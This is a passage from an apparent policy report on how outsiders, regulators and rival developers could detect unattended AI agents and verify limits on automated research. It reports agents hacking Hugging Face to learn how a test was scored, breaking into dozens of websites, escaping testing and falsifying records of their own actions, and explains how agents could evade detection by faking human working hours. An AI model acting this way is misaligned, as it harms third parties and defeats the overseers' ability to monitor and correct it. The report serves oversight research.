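These cases don't show that unattended agents usually leave obvious traces, because outsiders are more likely to find the agents that do. Suppose that 100 groups of agents misbehave on the open web in a year, 20 of them conspicuous and 80 discreet. If outsiders find half of the conspicuous groups and one in fifty of the discreet ones, they will find an average of 10 conspicuous groups and 1.6 discreet ones. Conspicuous groups would then make up about 86% of the known cases but only 20% of the total. These figures are invented, but any large difference in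 the chance of discovery will distort the known cases in this way.

The same problem affects comparisons between developers. All the agents in these cases were OpenAI's, but OpenAI may not have had more incidents than its rivals. Its name was in the data that volunteers used for their searches, which made them more likely to find its agents than anyone else's. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

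Known cases are also weak evidence of how long unattended agents usually go unnoticed. Hugging Face detected its intruder within days, while the wiki agents were not recognised as agents for about three months. An average of those delays would leave out the cases nobody has found yet, which have the longest delays.

Inside OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues could measure part of what they had missed. They randomly sampled 100 messages from the agents' message board and searched their transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Outsiders can't do this because they have no complete list of agents' activity on the web to sample from.

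A developer or research group could estimate how often outsiders detect unattended agents by running harmless ones on websites whose owners had agreed to take part, keeping a full record of what each agent did, and asking independent searchers to find them. If the searchers found 30 of 100 planted agents, their estimated detection rate for agents of that kind would be 30%. Some of the agents would need to avoid giving names and leave few posts, because testing only talkative agents would reproduce the bias in the known cases.

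## What experts think can be detected, and which deployments leave no trace

Without measured detection rates, anyone deciding how to look for unattended agents has to rely partly on expert judgement. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners for *Signals in the Noise*, which the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact published on 23 June 2026. Some worked in AI security, cybersecurity operations or AI safety research. Others were investigators who use public information, for example to track weapons proliferation or document human rights abuses. The small team had twelve weeks, and its sample reflects the professional communities it could reach most easily. The team also promised interviewees anonymity, so readers can't check their expertise or interests.

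The interviews were about loss of control, meaning AI systems that act outside human direction. This overlaps with unattended operation but isn't the same. An agent that faithfully carries out an approved task overnight is unattended but under control, and a system can deceive a user who is watching it. Signs that help detect one may therefore be of little use for detecting the other.

### Twelve traces and their ratings

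Bollinger and colleagues list twelve traces an outsider might look for. Feasibility is how reliably an analyst could find the trace today, allowing for agents that hide it. Value is how much an analyst would learn from finding it.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in which users report deceptive or disobedient AI behaviour | High | High |
| Doing far more than a task requires, or using great skill on a trivial target | High | High |
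| Network traffic to the companies that serve advanced models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is really doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies of a system on other machines | Low, but high with a regulator's access | High |
| Purchasing records, budgets and filings that show an institution drifting from its aims | High | Medium |
| Public code repositories, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
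| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| A software vendor's security record and list of components | Medium | Medium |
| Typical habits in how agents set up websites and servers | Medium | Medium |
| Chains of decisions that a person would be unlikely to make | Medium | Medium |
| Continuous activity at a pace no person could keep up | Medium | Low |

The researchers assigned these ratings themselves, using the interviews and published work, and call them working assessments. Some rest on very few interviews, with four for the chapter on network traces and three for the one on behaviour. All three behaviour interviewees said that an agent's output is the best evidence. If only half of all experts thought so, three chosen at random would still all say so one time in eight.

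They reasoned that human attackers do no more than they need to because their time and energy are limited. One interviewee said that a person hiding malicious code might disguise one function and rename a few variables, while an autonomous AI would disguise the entire codebase. He also expected such a system to use the skills of a state-backed hacking team on insignificant targets.

This is better evidence that software did the work than that nobody was watching. A person can easily tell an agent to disguise a whole codebase and then watch it do so. To judge whether an agent did too much, an observer must also know what its task was. The attack on Hugging Face fits the description, because hundreds of agents broke into a company mainly to learn how a test was scored, but investigators established that motive from transcripts inside OpenAI.

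User-reported transcripts also get the top rating for both feasibility and value. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, searched more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026 and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, or about 0.4%. No other trace in the table has evidence on that scale. However, a transcript becomes public only if someone shares it, so the method is poorly suited to finding agents whose work nobody reads. The rating also isn't fully independent, because Tommy Shaffer Shane, who co-wrote the think tank's study, was the expert adviser to Bollinger and colleagues and helped shape their recommendations.

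### Timing works until someone tries to defeat it

Continuous activity gets a low value because an agent can easily imitate human hours. One of the three people interviewed about behaviour said attackers had long randomised the timing of their software to avoid detection. Another expected a rogue AI to work in the daytime and stop overnight. The third thought there might be nothing to disguise, because an agent in no hurry could divide a large job into steps that happen to run at a human pace.

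Investigators interviewed for a different chapter were more positive, and broadly considered timing the most immediately useful technique. Their clearest example was an agent active on a code repository for 56 hours without a break. They expected timing to become less useful, since an operator can tell an agent to keep office hours and take lunch breaks and holidays. The ratings reflect this uncertainty, with the chapter on behaviour rating the feasibility of using timing as low and the final table rating it as medium.

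In the platform records that Zheng and colleagues analysed, tasks started by users followed the working day and automatically triggered tasks did not. This is compatible with the sceptics' view, because most of the platform's customers had no reason to disguise when their agents ran, while the sceptics were describing an agent that is trying to hide. Timing can therefore help estimate how much automated work cooperative operators run, but it is weak evidence that a suspicious account has a person behind it.

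An agent that imitates a person by keeping a 40-hour week runs only 24% of the time, so an operator would need at least five such agents to match one that never stops. That would deter only operators who need results quickly.

### Watching traffic to the companies that serve advanced models

One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, described monitoring traffic to model providers as "the single most reliable detection strategy available today." The director argued that a frontier model needs at least eight to sixteen GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI models, and that some designs need 72 or more. Few companies can serve such models, so an agent that uses one must send its requests to one of those companies, and an observer can look for connections to their network addresses.

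Bollinger and colleagues adopt this conclusion in their summary and attribute it to "the expert interviews", but they quote only the director in support of it. A software engineer who builds AI products told them that trying to distinguish agents from people by technical traces would be "futile", because both use the same devices and channels.

They also include a caveat that considerably weakens the claim. So many developers now use these services that traffic volume is not a reliable signal, and only unusual scale or timing stands out. They estimate that a very active agent might write 5 million tokens a day, costing about $75. Twenty programmers whose coding agents each write 250,000 tokens a day would produce the same amount. An observer who can't rely on volume must rely on timing, which has the lowest value in the table. Looking for unusual patterns in general also has a poor record.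 A security engineer said of years of attempts to flag abnormal server and browser behaviour automatically, "we never really succeeded at that."

A connection to a model provider is therefore good evidence that a machine is using an AI service, but not that an agent is running unattended.

It is also unclear who would monitor this traffic. Bollinger and colleagues say outsiders can do it without privileged access, but they compare the method to signals intelligence (intercepting communications), which is mostly the work of state agencies. An independent researcher can't normally see other people's connections. An employer sees only its own network, and a model provider has better evidence in its own records.

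An internet provider could observe many customers at once. Bollinger and colleagues say UK law already requires internet providers to keep a year of records, and they suggest investigating whether anonymous, combined data from them could be used. Such data could show, for example, whether traffic to AI companies is growing at night. It could not identify a particular agent, because anonymising removes the caller's identity.

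### What an outsider sees of four kinds of deployment

Bollinger and colleagues sort agents into four types by where the model and the surrounding software run. An agent can fit more than one type.

When a bank runs an agent in its own cloud account to check loan applications, the bank has detailed logs and the model provider may have some. An outsider sees almost nothing unless someone makes a mistake, such as leaving a monitoring page open to the internet. Even the bank's logs could overstate human supervision, because they would record a hasty approval as human review. Interviewees warned that people check an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful. Bollinger and colleagues cite reports of military officers who approved targets proposed by an AI system in as little as twenty seconds.

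A software vendor may run the same agent for hundreds of client companies. Each client receives a filtered report of its own activity, and only the vendor can compare activity across clients. An outsider can look up the vendor's security record and any list the vendor publishes of the product's software components. These may reveal risks in the product before a client adopts it, but not whether the agent is running or whether anyone is supervising it.

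The invoicing agent is an example of **local software with a remote model**. Of the four types, only this one regularly produces traffic that outsiders on the network path could see going to a model provider.

**Entirely local.** The operator downloads a model and runs it on its own hardware, so there is no provider, account or bill for using the model. Bollinger and colleagues think this leaves almost no external traces. If the agent causes trouble, a report from someone who dealt with it may be the only public sign that it exists.

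That estimate is right for traffic to model providers but too low for websites. A site receives the same page requests wherever the model runs. The browser experiments also suggest that detectors mostly recognise the software operating the browser, so running the model locally would not by itself hide an agent from them.

### Are local models too weak to matter?

Several interviewees doubted that local agents were a near-term threat. One said models that run on computers costing under $5,000 were "really not that smart". The same person said memory prices had tripled between 2024 and early 2026, and expected rising costs to push advanced AI towards large cloud companies. If that happens, monitoring those companies would become more useful.

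Tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, suggest the opposite. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports results for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, rated GLM-5.2 as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

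GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, came close in hacking ability to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for public release. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of this ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's September tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Anthropic sells closed models and so has an interest in warning about open ones, but the two government bodies had already found a small gap with GLM-5.2.

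The gap may be wider on harder tasks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, relaying a WIRED report, describes tests by the evaluation company Vals. A DeepSeek open-weight model met 73% of the objectives, and a restricted OpenAI model met about 81%. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's, DeepSeek's model met 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's met 27. Most of this evidence concerns hacking in simulated networks, and AISI's networks had no active defenders.

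None of these results shows that a $5,000 computer can run a model like GLM-5.2, so the interviewee may still be right about cheap hardware, but an operator can use more expensive machines. The director estimates that eight to sixteen GPUs are enough for some frontier systems, and a company or a well-funded criminal group could buy or rent that many. If it rents them, the cloud host has a payment record and can see that the machine is busy, but no model provider receives the operator's requests. Bollinger and colleagues were perhaps too quick to infer from the weakness of consumer computers that capable agents would have to rely on a few large companies. Their interviewees also couldn't have considered GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released only a week before the report came out.

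Ordinary work is also moving to open-weight models. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that Revolut, a financial technology company, moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%. An observer who watches only traffic to Anthropic's and OpenAI's addresses would now miss those engineers' agents, whether Revolut runs the models itself or pays someone else to host them.

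### A developer's own agents

The four types don't properly cover internal deployment, where a developer uses its own model inside the company. The closest match is the bank with an agent in its cloud, but the bank's model provider is a separate company that may keep its own logs. The developer's requests never cross a public API, so possibly no other company has a record of them.

When a company releases a model, outsiders learn about it from users, researchers, journalists and competitors. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal deployment produces none of these signals. According to the primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), developers could plausibly run internal systems with little scrutiny and incomplete safeguards, though there was no public evidence either way.

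This omission is serious because the more catastrophic of Bollinger and colleagues' two scenarios begins with internal deployment. An agent in a developer's research system requests extra computing power and copies itself to outside servers. They suggest watching for public signs such as unusual hiring, staff departures and accidental leaks. They note that in March 2026 Anthropic revealed the existence of Mythos Preview by leaving documents in an unsecured data store. Such a leak can reveal a model weeks before its announcement, but only an unusually detailed one would show whether anyone was supervising the model's work.

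Bollinger and colleagues could not test their ratings on real incidents because nobody had confirmed a suitable one when they published. The agents on the German wiki had largely stopped posting the day before publication. The attack on Hugging Face a few weeks later came from an internal test, so monitoring customers' traffic to model providers would probably not have detected it. Outsiders noticed it because the agents entered another company's systems. Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web* reports that OpenAI's agents hacked dozens of corporate and government websites in all.

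Outsiders can find much less evidence of agents that stay inside the developer's network. One interviewee suggested tracking the construction of large data centres through satellite images and announcements of chip purchases, which can help estimate how much computing power a developer has. But a data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are used to answer customers' questions or to run unattended research agents.

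## What regulators and rival developers can obtain

A regulator with legal powers can ask a developer how it uses its own agents, and in some cases can send officials to check the answer. A rival developer has to rely on what the other company publishes and on its own observations, unless both companies agree to let someone check.

### What the European Commission may demand

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Before then, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to one model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or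 five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not led to access.

The European Commission would normally start by requesting information. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, it may ask a provider for the documents that the Act already requires it to draw up, or for "any additional information" needed to assess whether the provider is complying. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

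The AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a serious risk at EU level, for example after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts for this work and to demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

More detailed rules came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says that access may include the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the machines that host it, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of the evaluation, so that the company can't study how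 officials test its model.

The regulation doesn't mention usage logs, which record what a model has been doing for customers or staff. The Commission could argue that employee-level access includes them, since some employees can presumably read them. But these rules cover access to a model, and a company could reply that the logs aren't part of the model. An information request looks like the easier way to get them, though the Commission would still have to explain why it needs them to judge whether the company is meeting a duty under the Act, such as the duty to assess and reduce serious risks.

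### What it has asked for since August

The Commission sent the first requests in late August 2026. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that more than thirty companies received them, and MLex adds that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Mondaq, these companies had not published summaries of their training data, and the requests to them concerned transparency and copyright. The Commission sent separate requests about safety to some of the developers of the most advanced models, which it did not name.

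The safety requests covered security, testing by outside experts and the monitoring of models already on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The monitoring questions are probably the most relevant to unattended agents, because a company can't describe how it monitors use without saying something about what it records.

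On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin relays. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Portuguese journalists that further questions went to both companies on 6 November. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* lists them: how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had since changed.

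Virkkunen said the companies' earlier incident reports, which the law requires, had not given the Commission an overall picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). When a company doesn't know, a regulator's legal power to request information is of limited use.

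The published questions cover agents that escaped, but not how many agents a company runs or how much of their work a person reviews. The European Commission does seem interested in the subject, though. It convened its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the AI Office briefed another advisory body on the automation of AI research.

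In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

### Querying a model, reading its logs and visiting its developer

Suppose a regulator wants to know how often people supervise a company's coding agent. The regulator could give the agent the invoicing task a thousand times. If the agent finishes 930 of the jobs without help, that shows it can usually do the task unattended, but not whether any customer or employee lets it work unsupervised.

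etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German news site Heise, reports that the European Commission is building its own secure environments to test advanced models. Such tests are useful for judging how dangerous an agent would be if nobody were watching it.

Researchers disagree about how much an auditor can learn from queries alone. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should also be able to examine a model's inner workings, so that they can attack it more effectively and find faults that ordinary prompts miss. They also want auditors to see material such as the developer's documents, internal test results and details of how it deploys the model.

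Information about deployment matters most for detecting unattended operation. An auditor with the full weights might still not know whether the company was running ten copies or ten thousand.

The usual objection to deeper access is that it puts security and trade secrets at risk. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's controls. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that query access avoids some of the risks of stronger access. It also argues that queries work on any kind of model and provide concrete evidence about the system under audit. But it calls query access the minimum an audit needs, and leaves open when an auditor should have more. Its position is closer to that of Casper and colleagues than it first appears, since they propose technical, physical and legal safeguards for deeper access.

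*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also claims that the results of such audits are guaranteed to match how a system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong for agents, because their behaviour depends on their tools, their instructions and who is watching. An auditor's test doesn't include the customer's files or a supervisor who might step in.

The regulator could answer more of its question from usage logs. It could ask for a table covering one week, with separate figures for customers and staff, showing the number of sessions longer than an hour, the share in which a person sent another message after the first, and the approval setting in each. The company might have trouble producing the table for API customers, because linking their requests into sessions is difficult, but it should be easier for its own employees and coding tools. The regulator would also have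 to trust the company's count or ask for a sample of the underlying sessions.

Inspectors could learn more, because they can examine an operator's own computers and talk to its staff. If an engineer approved 400 commands in an afternoon, the logs would show only the approvals, but inspectors could ask her whether she read the commands.

The AI Office gained inspection powers in July 2026, when an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, added an article to the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* gives the text. Officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the police if the company obstructs them. They may also inspect remotely. If national law requires a court's permission, the court may check that the measures are proportionate but not whether the investigation is necessary.

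The AI Office can also order a company to keep data, which may be more useful than entering its premises. In the Australian case, the health agency may have lost the relevant logs before it heard about the agent's visit. A regulator that learns of an incident early could prevent such a loss, at least for records held by companies the order covers.

These powers apply only to some AI systems, meaning products built on models. According to Mondaq, the AI Office supervises systems from the same company as the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Claude Code seems to belong to the first group. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems for law enforcement and border control and some used by banks. If the bank in the earlier example built its loan agent on another company's model, the AI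 Office would generally have no right to inspect it, though a national authority might.

Staff numbers also limit what the AI Office can do. Before its new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news service Agence Europe. That is enough people to review a table of session counts, but too few to read the sessions themselves. Even the team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had too many transcripts to read without help.

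### Does the AI Act cover research inside a company?

An agent that improves its developer's next model may never serve a customer. Lawyers cited by Constantin say the AI Act's research exemptions put testing outside the regulator's reach. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the two companies' cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

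Bloomberg's sources describe a possible counter-argument that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On this view, a company that sells a model in Europe has to manage the risks it creates, even if something goes wrong before the model is on sale.

The argument is stronger for the attack on Hugging Face, which caused harm, than for agents that stay inside a company's network. A developer that quietly has agents do most of its research has harmed nobody yet, and could say the exemption protects exactly this kind of work. The Commission could respond that the risk comes from the resulting model, which the company intends to sell. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a developer can contest any request about its internal agents.

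EU officials can demand documents and access from a company that sells its models in Europe, and fine it if it refuses. But they can't enter buildings in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their research, to check whether the answers are true.

### Incident reports in the United States

Two American states have passed laws relevant to agents inside companies. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most powerful models to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report.

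The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Under the California law, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. An agent that entered a government website without authorisation and then left would probably not count as a loss of control, and whether it would count as deception is open to dispute.

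These deadlines also start only when the developer notices something. In the Australian case, a 72-hour rule would have shortened OpenAI's delay in telling the government, but not the weeks that passed before OpenAI knew.

California also requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This requirement is unusual because it covers internal deployment even when nothing has gone wrong. But the law doesn't require developers to report how many agents they run or how many hours those agents run without review. A developer could conclude that its agents pose little risk and say almost nothing about how closely its staff supervise them.

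### Cloud companies and their customers

Operators that rent computing power leave a record with the provider. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule had not been finalized two years later.

Such a rule would help someone responding to an intrusion trace an agent to a rented machine and then to a named customer, even if the operator ran a downloaded model and had no account with a model provider. It would not help a regulator tell whether the customer was supervising the agent. It would also not cover American customers or developers that own their data centres. A determined operator could rent through a front company, much as the rival laboratories in Anthropic's reports used resellers.

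### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. If they keep these promises, the evaluators could see internal deployment directly, without waiting for an incident or for a court to interpret the AI Act.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed that people inside a company can correct outsiders' mistakes. But the investigators arrived after the attack and examined only that event. Permanent evaluators could instead take a random sample of ordinary sessions each week and measure how often a person reviewed the steps.

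The value of evaluators' figures would depend on the terms of their arrangement with the company. An evaluator who can choose any session from a full list has much better evidence than one who receives a selection from the company. It also matters whether the evaluator can publish without the company making cuts. If the arrangement is voluntary, the company can withdraw it when the findings become awkward. By comparison, the EU's rules for its own experts require the Commission to consider an expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months, and a provider can object to an expert but cannot dismiss one.

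### What one developer can learn about another

A rival developer has four lawful sources of information, and each leaves out the number of agents the other company runs for itself.

A rival developer can query another company's public models like any customer. Its engineers can test how long an agent works before it fails and how much help it needs. From this they can judge what the company could automate. They can't query a model that the company keeps for its own staff, which may be more capable than anything on sale.

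A rival developer can read what a company publishes. For example, it can conclude from Anthropic's figures on its own staff that employees were interrupting Claude Code less. But the average number of interruptions per session doesn't show how many sessions there were, and it excludes scripted runs. The company also decides what to measure and when to stop publishing.

Regulators and rival developers can estimate a company's computing power from satellite images, electricity permits and chip purchases, but even a perfect estimate gives only an upper limit on the number of agents it runs. In an invented example, a data centre uses 100 megawatts and each AI chip needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling, so the site holds about 50,000 chips. If eight chips can serve 100 agents at once, the site could run 625,000 agents. If the company uses 1% of the chips for agents and the rest for training, it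 runs 6,250 there. If it uses them all for training, it runs none. The electricity use would be about the same in all three cases.

Finally, the rival may be a customer, which is how Anthropic says it learned about some of Alibaba's research. This is the most detailed source, but it covers only work that the rival chose to send to a competitor. A developer with a good model of its own has little reason to send sensitive research to a competitor, and would have even less after promising to limit such research.

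Even combined, these sources may not show how much of its research a company has left to agents. A rival could learn that the company has a capable agent, enough chips to run half a million copies, and staff who rarely interrupt it. All of this would be equally true whether the company had handed over most of its research or had barely started to.

### Checking a promise to limit automated research

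If developers agreed to limit automated AI research, they would first have to decide what to count. The table gives three possibilities.

| What the companies limit | Evidence a checker needs | What the check could miss | What it could reveal to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power that agents use for research | Records of chip use, with a purpose for each job | Research labelled as product work | How the company divides its chips between projects |
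| How long an agent may run before a person approves its next step | Session logs with the time of each approval | Approvals given without reading | Code, experiments and results in the logs |
| The share of experiments that agents choose themselves | Research plans, logs and interviews with staff | An agent's idea that a person presents as their own | The company's research ideas |

Computing power is the easiest to measure because it requires no judgement about anyone's attention. It is also the least informative about supervision, since an agent that works for an hour with a researcher beside it may use as many chips as one that works alone. A limit on unreviewed running time relates more directly to supervision, but a company could meet it with hasty approvals, so the checker would need to look at how long people took over them.

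A checker also needs a complete list of sessions, because a sample can't include sessions that the company has hidden by leaving them off the list. With a complete list, a small random sample is enough to catch a company that breaks the rule often. If 5% of sessions break it, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, because 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95. If only 1% break it, the checker needs about 300 for the same chance. These calculations assume that the checker recognises a violation on seeing it.

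To test whether the list is complete, the checker could compare it with the total chip-hours available. The data centre in the earlier example has 50,000 chips, which provide 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the company's records account for 97.5% of them. The missing 2.5% equals 1,250 chips running all month, which could serve about 15,600 agents around the clock at eight chips per 100 agents. Repairs and idle time could easily explain the gap, so the checker would need an independent way to confirm that the chips were idle.

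*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, examines how governments could do this sort of checking for sites with thousands of advanced chips. It identifies six approaches that are largely independent, so a company that evaded one would still have to evade the others. One relies on security features inside the chips, and two rely on separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example through programmes that encourage employees to report violations.

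Devices that the developer doesn't control would also address a problem from the Hugging Face investigation, where some agents had falsified the records of their own actions. But Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them, and that governments could abuse such monitoring without safeguards.

They deal with agreements between states. A promise between two companies would have fewer resources behind it, and neither company could compel the other to install anything. Employees may therefore be the most practical source of evidence at first. A large research group can't easily hide from its staff that agents are choosing the experiments. But an employee who reports this risks their career, and may see only one team's work.

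### Keeping research secret from the checker

The records that would prove compliance are also the ones a rival would most like to read. A week of internal session logs might contain unpublished methods, training code and the results of failed experiments, which could save a competitor months of work. Competition law may also restrict what rivals can tell each other about their research plans. Two leading developers therefore seem unlikely to open their logs to each other.

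An intermediary could read the logs and tell the companies only the result. The EU's rules for companies facing fines could serve as a model. When such a company needs to see confidential documents that others have submitted, the Commission can show them to a few named outside lawyers and technical experts, who may not pass them on to the company that hired them. Until three years after the investigation ends, these people must tell the Commission if they take a job with that company or a competitor.

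If a company announced each month what share of its experiments agents had chosen, competitors might infer from a sudden rise that it had a much better model. A statement that the share was within the limit would reveal less, but it would also give outsiders less warning, because it would be the same whether the company was just below the limit or far below it.

Competitors who can't see each other's secrets also have to trust the intermediary. If it is a government, companies in other countries may suspect it of passing information to its own industry. An intermediary that the companies pay for has a reason to please them.

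The AI Office could conceivably take the role in Europe, since CADE reports that the Office can accept binding commitments from companies. Two developers could each make the same commitment to the Office, which would then check both. The AI Act allows the Office to use what it collects in an inspection only for the purposes of the Act, so it could not give one company's records to the other. But the commitment would have to concern something the Act covers, which raises the dispute over research again, and the inspectors would still have no right to enter a laboratory in California.
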